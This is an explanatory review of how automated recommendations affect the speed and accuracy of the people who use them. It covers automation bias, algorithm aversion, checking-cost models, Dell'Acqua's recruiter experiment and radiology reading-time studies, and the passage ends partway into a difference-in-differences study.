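# How automated decision systems change the pace and judgement of the humans who use them

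## What does it mean to decide with an automated recommendation?

Automated decision systems are computer programs that turn data about a case into a prediction, a ranking or a suggested action. Some, such as spam filters, act alone. Many others give advice to a person who makes the final decision. For example, software marks suspicious spots on medical images for radiologists, judges receive risk scores before bail hearings, credit models rate applicants for loan officers, and coding assistants propose the next lines of a program. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study how this advice affects the people who receive it, in particular whether they decide faster or better. They often use different terms for the same concept, and a term they share sometimes has more than one meaning.

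A radiologist opens a chest scan on which software has already drawn a box around a spot in the left lung. She has to decide whether to accept the flag and how long to look at the scan before making up her mind.

Those choices can vary independently. She may glance at the box, agree and sign the report within twenty seconds, or read the whole scan for four minutes and then agree, and the patient's doctor receives the same report either way. She may also dismiss the box at once because the software has flagged rib shadows all morning, or dismiss it after comparing the scan with last year's. Her speed alone doesn't show how careful she was, because twenty seconds is enough for an obvious nodule, and she could easily spend four minutes looking for reasons to agree with the box.

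A recommendation is a suggested action, such as "order a follow-up scan". A prediction only gives a probability, such as "12% chance of cancer", and somebody has to weigh the harms of each possible error to get from the probability to an action. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) write that step as a rule: act if the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless follow-up, the threshold is odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, and a patient at 12% should have the scan. If a miss is only four times as bad, the threshold rises to 20% and the same patient can go home. A system that displays recommendations has this ratio built in. A doctor who overrides the system, meaning she departs from its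 recommendation, may therefore accept the 12% and disagree only with the ratio.

### Features of the system and measures of pace

Three features of such a system may affect both of the radiologist's choices. Latency is the time the machine takes to give its answer, which for her is effectively zero because the box was there before she looked. Friction is the effort needed to accept or reject the answer, such as one click to accept and a typed justification to reject. Opacity is her inability to see what the answer is based on; she can see where the box is, but not what in the image led the software to draw it.

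Opacity matters less when the user can easily check the answer without knowing how the system reached it. If the system draws a box on an image, she can look at the spot. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, contrasts such flags with diagnostic conclusions in fluent prose, which take much the same reasoning to check as to reach. Sánchez suggests this may be one reason why AI has helped doctors detect things more than it has helped them reason through open-ended cases, but rightly calls this a hypothesis, because the trials did not test it.

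Pace needs similar care, since at least three quantities go by the name of speed:

- Decision time is the time a person spends on one case, from seeing it to deciding it.
- Turnaround time runs from the request to the result, including any wait in a queue.
- Throughput is the number of cases a person or organisation completes in a given period.

Suppose a radiologist takes five minutes to read each scan, and each scan first waits 55 minutes in a queue. The hospital installs software that moves flagged scans to the front. The report on a flagged scan is now ready after ten minutes instead of sixty, which could matter a great deal to that patient. The radiologist still spends five minutes on each scan and completes twelve an hour, and unflagged scans wait a little longer.

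Suppose a different tool cuts her reading time from five minutes to four. On a quiet night, when only ten scans arrive each hour, she completes ten an hour with or without the tool. Her decision time falls by a fifth, but her throughput stays the same. If a senior colleague countersigns every report at the end of the shift, turnaround doesn't change either. Throughput can also rise while decision time stays the same, for example if the department lets the software clear some scans without a radiologist opening them.

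Published figures include all these kinds of measure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of software that flags blood clots in the lungs, cites a meta-analysis by Chen and colleagues in which AI assistance cut reading time, a decision time, by 27%. Sánchez describes a trial in four stroke centres where automated detection of blocked arteries, combined with group messaging, brought the start of clot removal forward by about 11 minutes. This is a turnaround time, and the messaging may have contributed more to the gain than any faster thinking by doctors. The same review reports a 44% fall in reading workload in MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening. That figure measures the work of the whole programme, not the time per mammogram.

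### Relying too much and too little

Reliance means acting on the machine's output, whether or not the output is right. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that a person may have to rely on a system they trust little. Overreliance means accepting a wrong recommendation. The radiologist overrelies if she reports a nodule because of the box when the spot in the lung is a rib shadow. Underreliance means rejecting a correct recommendation, as she does if she dismisses the box and the nodule is real.

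Automation bias means giving the machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, and automation neglect means giving it less. Both terms describe how a person uses the machine, so a single bad outcome is not enough to establish either. Suppose a technician has no information of his own about an alarm that is right 97 times in 100, and no way to check it. If false alarms and missed faults are about equally harmful, his sensible policy is to follow it every time. He will overrely in three cases out of 100, because he follows the alarm when it is wrong, but he does not have automation bias.

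Agarwal and colleagues define automation neglect and automation bias precisely, drawing on the economist Grether's work on how people revise beliefs. Suppose a radiologist estimates from her own reading that the odds of disease are 1 to 4, or 20%, and the AI's output is four times as likely to appear when the disease is present as when it is absent. She should multiply the odds by four, which gives 1 to 1, or 50%. With automation neglect, she multiplies by less than four, perhaps by two, and arrives at 33%. With automation bias, she multiplies by more than four, perhaps by sixteen, and arrives at 80%.

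But she and the AI examined the same X-ray, so her 20% already reflects part of what the AI's output conveys. The factor of four should count only what the AI adds to her own reading. Someone who forgets this counts the shared evidence twice, an error that Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. They show that automation neglect alone would still leave a person better off with the AI than without it, while double counting can make her worse off. The radiologists in their study made both errors.

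### From cockpits to forecasters

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. By the 1990s flight computers calculated routes and diagnosed faults as well as flying the plane, and psychologists working with NASA's Ames Research Center began to study how this affected crews. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had "automation bias" in its subtitle. *Automation Bias*, also by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, studied pilots who flew with computerised displays and defined the bias by the errors that follow when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

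*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this programme, sorts the errors into two types. A commission error is following an automated directive without checking it, or despite other evidence against it. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not announce it. The radiologist can make an omission error too, because she can easily take a lung without a box for a healthy one, although nobody has told her that it is healthy.

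People overlook things with or without computers, so Skitka had 80 students fly simulated flights, half with a monitoring aid and half without. The aid announced events such as a gauge moving into its red zone, but failed to announce six of the 100 events. The aided students missed more of those six than the unaided students did, though they did better over all 100 events.

This older definition is mainly about effort, since the person stops looking for other evidence. The definition in Agarwal and colleagues is about how much weight the person gives the machine's recommendation, so it also covers someone who looks at everything and still relies too much on the machine. Skitka recognised the difference and ran further studies in which automated and other information were equally prominent, to learn whether people fail to seek the other evidence or notice it and discount it.

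A separate line of research started from the opposite complaint, that people ignore good algorithms. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and concluded that statistical formulas beat human judges. A later meta-analysis of 136 studies found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Professionals often still preferred human judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, named this reluctance and proposed a cause: people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. In their first study, 361 participants played an admissions officer who forecasts how well business students will do. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts. All participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10. Those who had watched the model chose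 it less often, even if they had also seen it forecast more accurately than they did.

Four years later, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the reverse. Across six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

### The weight of advice

Logg and colleagues did not ask people to pick one forecaster. They measured how far people moved. A participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate, and the weight of advice is the share of the distance that he has covered:

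weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (machine's estimate − first estimate)

If a person's first estimate is 40, the machine's is 60 and the person's final estimate is 55, the person has moved 15 of a possible 20, so the weight given to the machine's estimate is 15/20 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the machine's estimate, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it. The weight is undefined when the machine's estimate equals the person's first estimate, because the possible movement is then zero.

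Whether 0.75 is too much weight on the machine depends on how accurate he and the machine are, which the formula leaves out. If neither errs systematically in one direction and their errors are unrelated, the best weight on the machine is his error variance divided by the sum of both variances. If his typical error is twice the machine's, his variance is four times as large and the best weight is 4/5 = 0.8, so 0.75 is slight automation neglect. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, so 0.75 is automation bias.

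This helps to reconcile some of the findings. Someone who gives a weight of 0.5 to an algorithm's advice and 0.3 to a human's, when both deserve 0.8, prefers the algorithm but still neglects it. Logg and colleagues report both a preference for algorithmic advice and a general tendency to give advice too little weight. Dietvorst and colleagues set a different task, an all-or-nothing choice, and found the aversion mainly after people had watched the algorithm err. The two papers therefore contradict each other less than their titles suggest, but *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) calls the dispute unsettled. It cites work by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised machine experts more heavily than human ones for identical error rates. Automation neglect also appeared in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people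 revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation (DGP means "data-generating process"). Participants kept giving weight to their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

All of this depends on a first estimate, as does much of the research in the field. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants decided once alone and again after seeing the advice. The first decision shows whether a person would have made the machine's mistake unaided. Without it, a simple count of overreliance would include such cases even though the advice changed nothing. But the radiologist with the box on her screen never makes a first decision, and requiring one would make her do the thinking that the box might have led her to skip.

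### Why acceptance rates prove so little

Organisations rarely have first estimates. They do have logs of how often staff accept the machine's recommendations, and a figure such as 97% looks damning, as if nobody were checking. Yet if 97 of every 100 recommendations are right, a careful reviewer will also accept about 97. Here are four reviewers who each see 1,000 recommendations, 30 of them wrong:

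| Reviewer | Accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 970 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects 30 at random | 970 | about 29 | about 29 |
| Accepts every error and rejects 30 sound recommendations | 970 | 30 | 30 |
| Accepts everything | 1,000 | 30 | 0 |

A reviewer who rejects every wrong recommendation can have the same acceptance rate as one who accepts them all. Let p be the share of recommendations that are right, o the share of wrong ones that the reviewer accepts, and u the share of right ones that she rejects. Her acceptance rate is p(1 − u) + (1 − p)o. A manager who knows this rate and p still can't work out o or u, because there is one equation with two unknowns. If p is 0.97, for example, an acceptance rate of 97% is compatible with any value of o from 0 to 1.

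Override rates have the same defect, since they measure the share of recommendations that people don't accept. Sánchez proposes them as a possible safety indicator for hospitals, alongside audits of how well doctors perform unassisted. They would need to be paired with a measure of that kind. Trends are also hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* found that disagreement between radiologists and the software declined sharply after deployment, which could have happened because radiologists learned when the software was reliable or because they stopped checking.

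Overreliance can only be seen in cases where the system's recommendation is known to be wrong, and these take a lot of work to find. If the system is wrong 3% of the time, a hospital has to establish the correct answer in more than 3,300 cases to collect 100 errors. In medicine, the correct answer may be uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues used the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists, and state that "accuracy" in their study means agreement with this panel. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* uses follow-up scans, but a later scan looks much the same whether treatment dissolved a clot or there never was one.

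Experimenters usually plant the errors themselves. Dratsch and colleagues, for example, showed 27 radiologists suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong, they could measure overreliance directly. Sánchez objects that 12 in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, which matters if people adjust their checking to the number of mistakes they meet.

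## Why might a recommendation speed a person up, or slow them down?

People who meet few mistakes may have a good reason to check less. Checking takes time, and most checks find nothing. A person who weighs this up will check a recommendation only if the check saves more than it costs:

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss from an uncaught error > cost of the check

*Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) describes 2023 research that explains overreliance as a choice between the effort of verifying a recommendation and the ease of accepting it, rather than simply as a bias.

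In a hypothetical example, an insurer's software recommends which claims to pay, and a reviewer can check each recommendation before signing it off. A check costs $2 of her time and catches half of the errors, and each uncaught error costs $100. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, a check saves $2.50 on average, so she checks every claim and 2.5% are still decided wrongly. The insurer then buys better software that is wrong in only 3% of cases. A check now saves $1.50 on average, less than its cost, so she stops checking and 3% of claims are decided wrongly.

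The better machine has made her faster and left more errors, but she was right to stop checking because each claim now costs less overall. A claim used to cost $4.50, with $2 for the check and $2.50 in expected losses, and now costs $3. Acemoglu et al. (2026) make the same point about AI in general, arguing that people may put in less effort mainly because they can now decide well without that effort.

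Checking stops being worthwhile once the software's error rate falls below 4%, the rate at which a check saves exactly $2. About 2% of claims end up wrong just above that rate, and about 4% just below it, where claims go unchecked. The insurer won't have fewer errors than it started with until the software's error rate is below 2.5%.

### When somebody else pays for the errors

The example assumes that the reviewer cares about the whole $100. Suppose instead that an uncaught error costs her $50, through a smaller bonus, and costs the insurer the other $50, while she still bears the full cost of the time she spends checking. If the software is wrong in 9% of cases, a check saves her an average of $2.25, so she checks. 4.5% of claims end wrong, and the total cost to her and the insurer is $6.50 a claim. If the error rate falls to 7%, a check saves her only $1.75, so she stops checking. 7% of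 claims then end wrong, and the total cost rises to $7 a claim. She is 75 cents a claim better off and the insurer is $1.25 worse off, so the improvement in the software has caused a combined loss of 50 cents a claim.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a general model of this conflict. A worker chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how much effort to spend checking the result. If she finds an error, she does the task herself, which takes time and may also go wrong, so checking is worth less than the simple rule suggests. If her own attempt costs $10 and succeeds three times in four, catching a $100 error is worth only $65 to her. At a 5% error rate, a check then saves about $1.63 on average, which is less than the check costs, so she would no longer make it.

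In this model, workers either do a task by hand, hand it to the AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. Two workers who differ only slightly in their ability to spot errors can work in quite different ways, because handing over half the tasks is never better than handing over all or none. A better AI can also lead workers who are poor at spotting errors to stop doing the task by hand, which may lower the quality of their work. This can happen even though the workers have no biases and know exactly how good the AI is, because they have less at stake than their employer.

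Huang and colleagues show how real data would fit their model using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. The clinician took about a third less time per case with the AI. The clinician got all 14 possible findings right in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI, while the AI alone did so in 14 cases. Huang and colleagues use the model to infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, despite spending most of the time checking. That 9% rests on a difference of a single case, and they offer the exercise as a demonstration, not a test of their theory.

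### Dell'Acqua's recruiters

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, contains a model of this kind and a field experiment. In the model, a recruiter decides whether a candidate is good enough. She uses a machine's signal to work out the probability that he is. She can act on that probability or find out for certain at a cost C, expressed as a fraction of the loss from a wrong decision. She investigates only if the probability lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, for example, she investigates every candidate whose probability is between 10% and 90% and goes along with the machine on the rest.

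A more precise machine produces more probabilities near 0 or 1, so she investigates fewer candidates. She is always right if the machine is useless, because she investigates everybody, or if it is perfect, because she doesn't need to investigate anybody. Between these extremes she makes some mistakes, so her accuracy first falls and then rises as the machine improves. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the model exaggerates the fall by assuming that investigation always finds the truth, but he argues that the basic tension would remain without that assumption.

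For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters, each with at least a year's experience, at their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter screened 44 applications for a software engineering post, judging the candidates only on their mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested its respondents' mathematics, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave each recruiter a near-perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first four applications came without AI advice, and the next eight were practice with the AI, with feedback after every decision. The results come from the last 32 applications, and he left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

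The table adds each group's estimated difference to the average for recruiters without AI:

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Correct interview decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score, 1 to 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

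Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, and the difference of 1.4 seconds is well within the margin of error. The times therefore do not really support the suggestion in the paper's title that the 85% AI made recruiters slack off. Recruiters with the 75% AI took 50% longer than the others. Recruiters had to click to open each part of an application, and those with the 75% AI clicked hardly more often than the others, so they probably spent the extra time thinking about what they had already opened.

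The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The share of correct interview decisions differs by only one percentage point between the 75% and 85% groups. If the two AIs had the same effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time (p = 0.52). On the accuracy score, which also reflects the recruiters' confidence in each decision, the 75% group did better by about 0.2 points (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). Dell'Acqua attributes most of the benefit of the 75% AI to experienced recruiters. Their score rose by 0.29 points with it, compared with 0.12 for less experienced recruiters, but these estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference between the two groups.

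Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite lesson from the same table. The 85% AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, but recruiters who used it were right only about 74% of the time. If anything, recruiters intervened too much. Recruiters with the 75% AI rejected its advice in 47% of cases, although only 25% of the advice was wrong, so they rejected correct advice in at least 22% of cases.

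Collins also notes that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. One group read that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes"; the other read that its AI had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". He suspects that these words mattered more than the numbers. The practice round could not have corrected the impression they gave, since over eight applications an 85% AI makes 1.2 mistakes on average and a 75% AI makes two. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. The HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua is a postdoctoral fellow, still presents the experiment as part of its foundational research.

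### Does less checking mean worse decisions?

In the insurance example and in Dell'Acqua's model, the reviewer either does a full check or none, and the check takes the same effort whether the reviewer is very unsure or almost certain. Real checks are often more flexible. A doctor, for example, can glance at one more image and stop as soon as she is sure enough.

Suppose a doctor keeps looking until she is 90% sure that a patient is ill or 90% sure that he is healthy. Without a machine, she starts at 50%. If the machine's advice moves her to 75%, she needs to look less, but she still stops at 90%. If it moves her to 95%, she doesn't look at all and is surer than she would have been without it. In both cases, the advice makes her faster without reducing her accuracy.

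*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) proves that this holds for every decision with only two possible states of the world, such as ill or healthy. The proof assumes that she revises her beliefs correctly, which the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did not do. It also assumes that the cost of evidence depends on how much uncertainty the evidence removes. The insurance example has a different result because each check there has a fixed cost, which breaks the second assumption.

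The guarantee also fails when there are three possible states. Chen and colleagues give the example of a treatment that greatly helps severe patients (10% of the total, with a payoff of 3), slightly helps mild ones (30%, payoff 1) and harms the rest (60%, payoff −3). Without AI, the doctor runs some tests on everyone, mainly because a severe case is worth finding, and also identifies some of the mild patients. An AI then tells her exactly which patients are severe. She treats those and stops testing the others, because finding a mild case isn't worth the effort on its own. The average payoff from her treatment decisions falls from 0.364 to 0.300, about 18%, and the mild patients lose out. But she also saves 0.244 in testing effort, so the payoff minus effort rises from 0.120 to 0.300. If the doctor bears the effort and the patients bear the consequences, they will disagree about whether the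 AI has helped.

In an online experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), participants judged whether statements were true or false after an AI showed them the probability that each was true. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, as Dell'Acqua's theory predicts, but this effect was too small to cancel the benefit of better information. For cases that a human had to decide, the best policy was to show the AI's full assessment, a result that Agarwal and colleagues contrast with Dell'Acqua's finding.

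Their argument depends on a curve that plots participants' accuracy against the probability the AI showed them. The curve bends upwards, so if a better AI replaces "70% likely to be true" with 50% for some statements and 90% for others, participants gain more accuracy on the second group than they lose on the first. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of test in their theory, and they predict no harm when there are only two possible states, as with true-or-false statements. Still, the fact-checking experiment used lay people and mostly varied how confident one AI was from case to case, whereas Dell'Acqua gave different AIs to different professionals, who could settle into a habit with theirs.

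### How advice can add work

In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter with a useless AI already investigates everybody, so a better AI can only reduce her effort. The model therefore cannot explain his most striking result, which is that recruiters with the 75% AI took ten seconds longer than those with no AI.

A recommendation might slow a person down because it is one more thing to read. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues that people need attention and time to use a prediction, and more of both if it carries more information. By that reasoning, a bare probability takes longer to use than a suggested action, though it also tells people more. However, Chen and colleagues show that people can make worse decisions when advice becomes easier to interpret, because they may then stop gathering evidence of their own.

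Resolving a disagreement with the software probably takes longer than reading its recommendation. A reviewer who thinks a claim is sound and sees the software reject it has to check whether she missed something. Suppose, again with invented figures, that she takes 60 seconds per claim without advice. Reading the recommendation adds 5 seconds, agreement then saves her 20, and disagreement adds 40. If she and the software disagree on 20% of claims, her average falls to 57 seconds. If they disagree on 30%, it rises to 63. The software slows her down when they disagree on more than 25% of claims, even if it is always right.

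A reviewer may also fear blame. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), McLaughlin and Spiess model people whose threshold for acting depends on the recommendation itself, not only on the information it contains. For example, if a wrong override would be three times as bad for the reviewer as a wrong acceptance, she should override only when she is more than 75% sure that the software is wrong, instead of 50%. The model covers which option she chooses, not how fast she chooses it, but the higher threshold could make her search longer for evidence, or accept the recommendation quickly if she thinks she'll never be sure enough to override it.

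Advice can add work even if it takes no effort to read. *Human and machine* (Boyaci, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2020; published in *Management Science* in 2024) models people who receive accurate input from a machine and absorb it without effort. In the model, this input always improves overall accuracy, though it may increase one type of error, such as false positives. It can also lead people to think harder, and this happens when they are most stretched, for instance by time pressure or multitasking.

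Good advice can give the busiest people more to do, as an example using Dell'Acqua's checking rule shows. Two recruiters each receive 30 applications, of which six are suitable, so rejecting an application unread carries a 20% risk of error. Either recruiter can settle a case for certain by reading the full file. The first has a quiet afternoon, and reading a file is 15% as bad for her as a wrong decision, so she reads all 30. The second has a full inbox, and reading a file is 30% as bad for her as a wrong decision, so she rejects all 30 unread.

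Now a machine gives ten of the applications a 40% chance of being suitable and the other twenty a 10% chance. Both recruiters read the ten and reject the twenty. The first used to read all 30 files, and she now misses two suitable candidates she would have found. The second, who used to read none, finds four she would have missed. The same advice has sped up the recruiter with time to spare and slowed down the one without. The first recruiter loses accuracy only because this example assumes she reads a file either in full or not at all. In the model by Boyaci and colleagues, she could have skimmed the twenty.

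### What each account predicts for decision time

The two accounts make different predictions if the machine's advice is compared with the person's own first impression of a case:

| The machine | If people weigh the cost of checking | If advice is extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with her | Faster, because an error now seems less likely and she can stop sooner | Slightly slower, because she does her usual work and also reads the advice |
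| Disagrees with her | Slower if she trusts both about equally; fast if she thinks the machine is far more reliable | Slower, because she has to resolve the conflict |
| Is unsure | About the same, or slower if she would otherwise have dismissed the case | Slightly slower, because she has read something that told her little |

The two accounts are easiest to tell apart when the person and the machine agree. Both predict a delay when she disagrees with a machine that is about as reliable as she is, but only the first predicts that she will save time when they agree. Both accounts can be true of the same person, in which case her average decision time depends on how often the machine agrees with her and how much she trusts it.

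However, someone who accepts recommendations without looking at the case never forms a first impression. They cannot notice that they disagree, so they will be equally quick with right and wrong recommendations. An average time over all cases doesn't show this. Dell'Acqua reports time only as such averages, so the extra ten seconds he found could come from long struggles over a few disagreements or from a little more care with every application. The extra time shrank from about 12 seconds in the first half of the scored applications to about 8 in the second, while the accuracy gain stayed much the same. People may therefore have spent some of the extra time learning to use the AI.

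## Do people decide faster when a machine advises them?

Most studies that measure decision time find that people decide somewhat faster with a machine's advice. However, the savings range from almost nothing to about three quarters of the time per case, and a few groups have slowed down. Nearly all the measurements come from medical imaging, because a radiologist's workstation can record when she opens a case and when she submits her decision. Some of the largest savings come from comparisons that don't separate the effect of the advice from that of easier cases, practice or different software.

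### The German mammography programme

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women and the 119 German radiologists who read their mammograms between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and each chose for every examination whether to use the usual viewing software or a viewer with AI. The AI group consists of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI viewer.

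The AI viewer puts a "normal" tag on the examinations that look least suspicious, which are more than half of the total. It also has a "safety net" for the 1.5% that look most suspicious. The radiologist first reads these without help, and if she judges one to be normal, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts her to reconsider.

The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations the AI tagged normal, 30 seconds for those it left unclassified and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. The means were much higher, at 39 seconds for examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds for all others, because a few very long readings raise a mean far more than a median.

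These figures do not show that the tag saved 14 seconds, because Eisemann and colleagues could measure time only in the AI viewer and don't know how long radiologists spent on similar examinations without the tag. The AI tags the mammograms that look most obviously healthy, which a radiologist would probably read quickly anyway. Safety-net examinations are ones that any radiologist would want to look at for longer, and when an alert appears, the recorded time includes a second look.

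The radiologists' freedom to choose their software causes a further problem. Some read all the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer, which could list them one after another, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer couldn't enlarge all four images at once for part of the study, and because colleagues who used other software had trouble displaying its annotations. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

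This kind of selection can greatly distort a comparison of times. Suppose a radiologist takes 20 seconds to read an easy mammogram and 60 seconds to read a hard one, whatever software she uses. She reads 80 easy and 20 hard ones in the AI viewer, an average of 28 seconds each. She reads 40 easy and 60 hard ones in her usual viewer, an average of 44 seconds each. Her average is 36% lower in the AI viewer only because she read more easy mammograms and fewer hard ones there.

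When Eisemann and colleagues compared the accuracy of the two groups, they corrected for selection by giving most weight to the kinds of examination, and the pairs of radiologists, that appeared in both. After this correction, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, and they recalled slightly fewer women for further tests (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3). Reading tagged examinations quickly therefore doesn't seem to have made the programme worse at finding cancer. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

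Reading time can't be corrected statistically in the same way, because the usual software didn't record times for the control group. The AI also classified that group's mammograms, but didn't show radiologists the results. With reading times for both groups, Eisemann and colleagues could have compared examinations where the AI's tag was visible with those where it was hidden.

### Reading the same cases twice

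Researchers can avoid this selection problem by giving the same people the same cases with and without advice. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, 2026) did this with six radiologists and 258 examinations, half of which showed a cancer. The radiologists first read all the cases without AI. At least two weeks later, they read them again in a new order, with AI that drew a box around the lesion and scored how likely it was to be malignant.

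The main result is that the median time per case fell by half, from 6.0 to 3.0 seconds. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.9%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.061). The individual results look rather different:

| Reader | Median seconds without AI | Median seconds with AI | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 82.9% | 80.2% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 74.4% | 83.7% |
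| 3 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 82.6% | 88.8% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 85.7% | 85.3% |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 69.0% | 79.5% |
| 6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 79.8% | 86.0% |

Only Reader 1's median reading time fell by more than a second, and Readers 3 and 6 showed no significant change. The pooled figure of 6.0 seconds for unaided readings is also hard to reconcile with the individual ones. All six radiologists read the same number of cases, and the spread of each one's times implies that at least 58% of unaided readings took 5.7 seconds or less, so the median of all unaided readings must be below 6.0 seconds.

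Reader 1, a breast specialist with 17 years of experience, took 40 seconds or more on a quarter of unaided readings. With the AI, three quarters of readings took four seconds or less. Reader 1 also missed fewer cancers with the AI but raised more false alarms, correctly clearing 64% of benign lesions compared with 75% without it.

Some of the time saved may have been time spent drawing rather than deciding, because without the AI the radiologists had to draw the box around the lesion themselves before the clock stopped. A breast ultrasound takes 10 to 15 minutes including the scan and the report, so saving three seconds would shorten it by 0.5% at most. Kwon and colleagues, some of whom work for the software's maker, Barreleye, make this point too.

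The savings were larger in a study from Singapore. Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, had 17 radiologists read 500 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Each radiologist spent six weeks reading them without AI. After a month's break, they read them again over six weeks with AI, which highlighted suspicious areas and gave each a risk score. A research assistant recorded the time for each case, including the time spent filling in a form. The table gives the averages without and then with AI:

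| | Consultants (4) | Senior residents (4) | Junior residents (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds, women without cancer | 73.1 → 57.5 | 55.5 → 44.6 | 66.7 → 43.4 |
| Seconds, women with cancer | 88.1 → 83.0 | 60.0 → 55.7 | 73.0 → 56.7 |
| Seconds, all women | 81.0 → 70.2 | 58.2 → 50.1 | 70.0 → 50.1 |
| Accuracy | 82.3% → 83.9% | 76.1% → 80.4% | 75.8% → 78.9% |

Junior residents saved 28% of their time, while consultants and senior residents saved 13% to 14%. All three groups saved more time on healthy women (18 seconds on average) than on women with cancer (11 seconds). Both groups of residents also became more accurate, but the consultants' gain was too small to rule out chance.

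The bigger time saving on healthy women would make sense if people stop looking sooner when a machine agrees with them. But the AI session always came second, so practice could explain part of the saving. By then the radiologists had read 500 more mammograms and knew the form well, and the junior residents probably had the most to learn. Goh and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which the ultrasound study shares. Starting half of the radiologists with the AI would have helped separate its effect from that of practice.

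Smaller experiments had similar results. In *Development and evaluation of a deep incremental learning system*, four radiologists read mammograms 19.5% faster with AI, with no significant change in accuracy. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports on a study in which three of five radiologists read each X-ray 6 to 17 seconds faster with AI. Accuracy did not improve overall, and some radiologists became less accurate with some AI systems because they raised more false alarms. In Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, however, radiologists took about 4% longer with AI.

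### Timing people at work

Experiments like these take radiologists away from their usual work. In *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead used 185,044 CT reports from two Beijing hospitals that had introduced AI for finding lung nodules. They measured the time from loading the images to submitting a draft report, and compared how it changed for chest scans, where the AI could help, with how it changed for other scans read by the same 74 radiologists. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changes drafting time equally for both kinds of scan.

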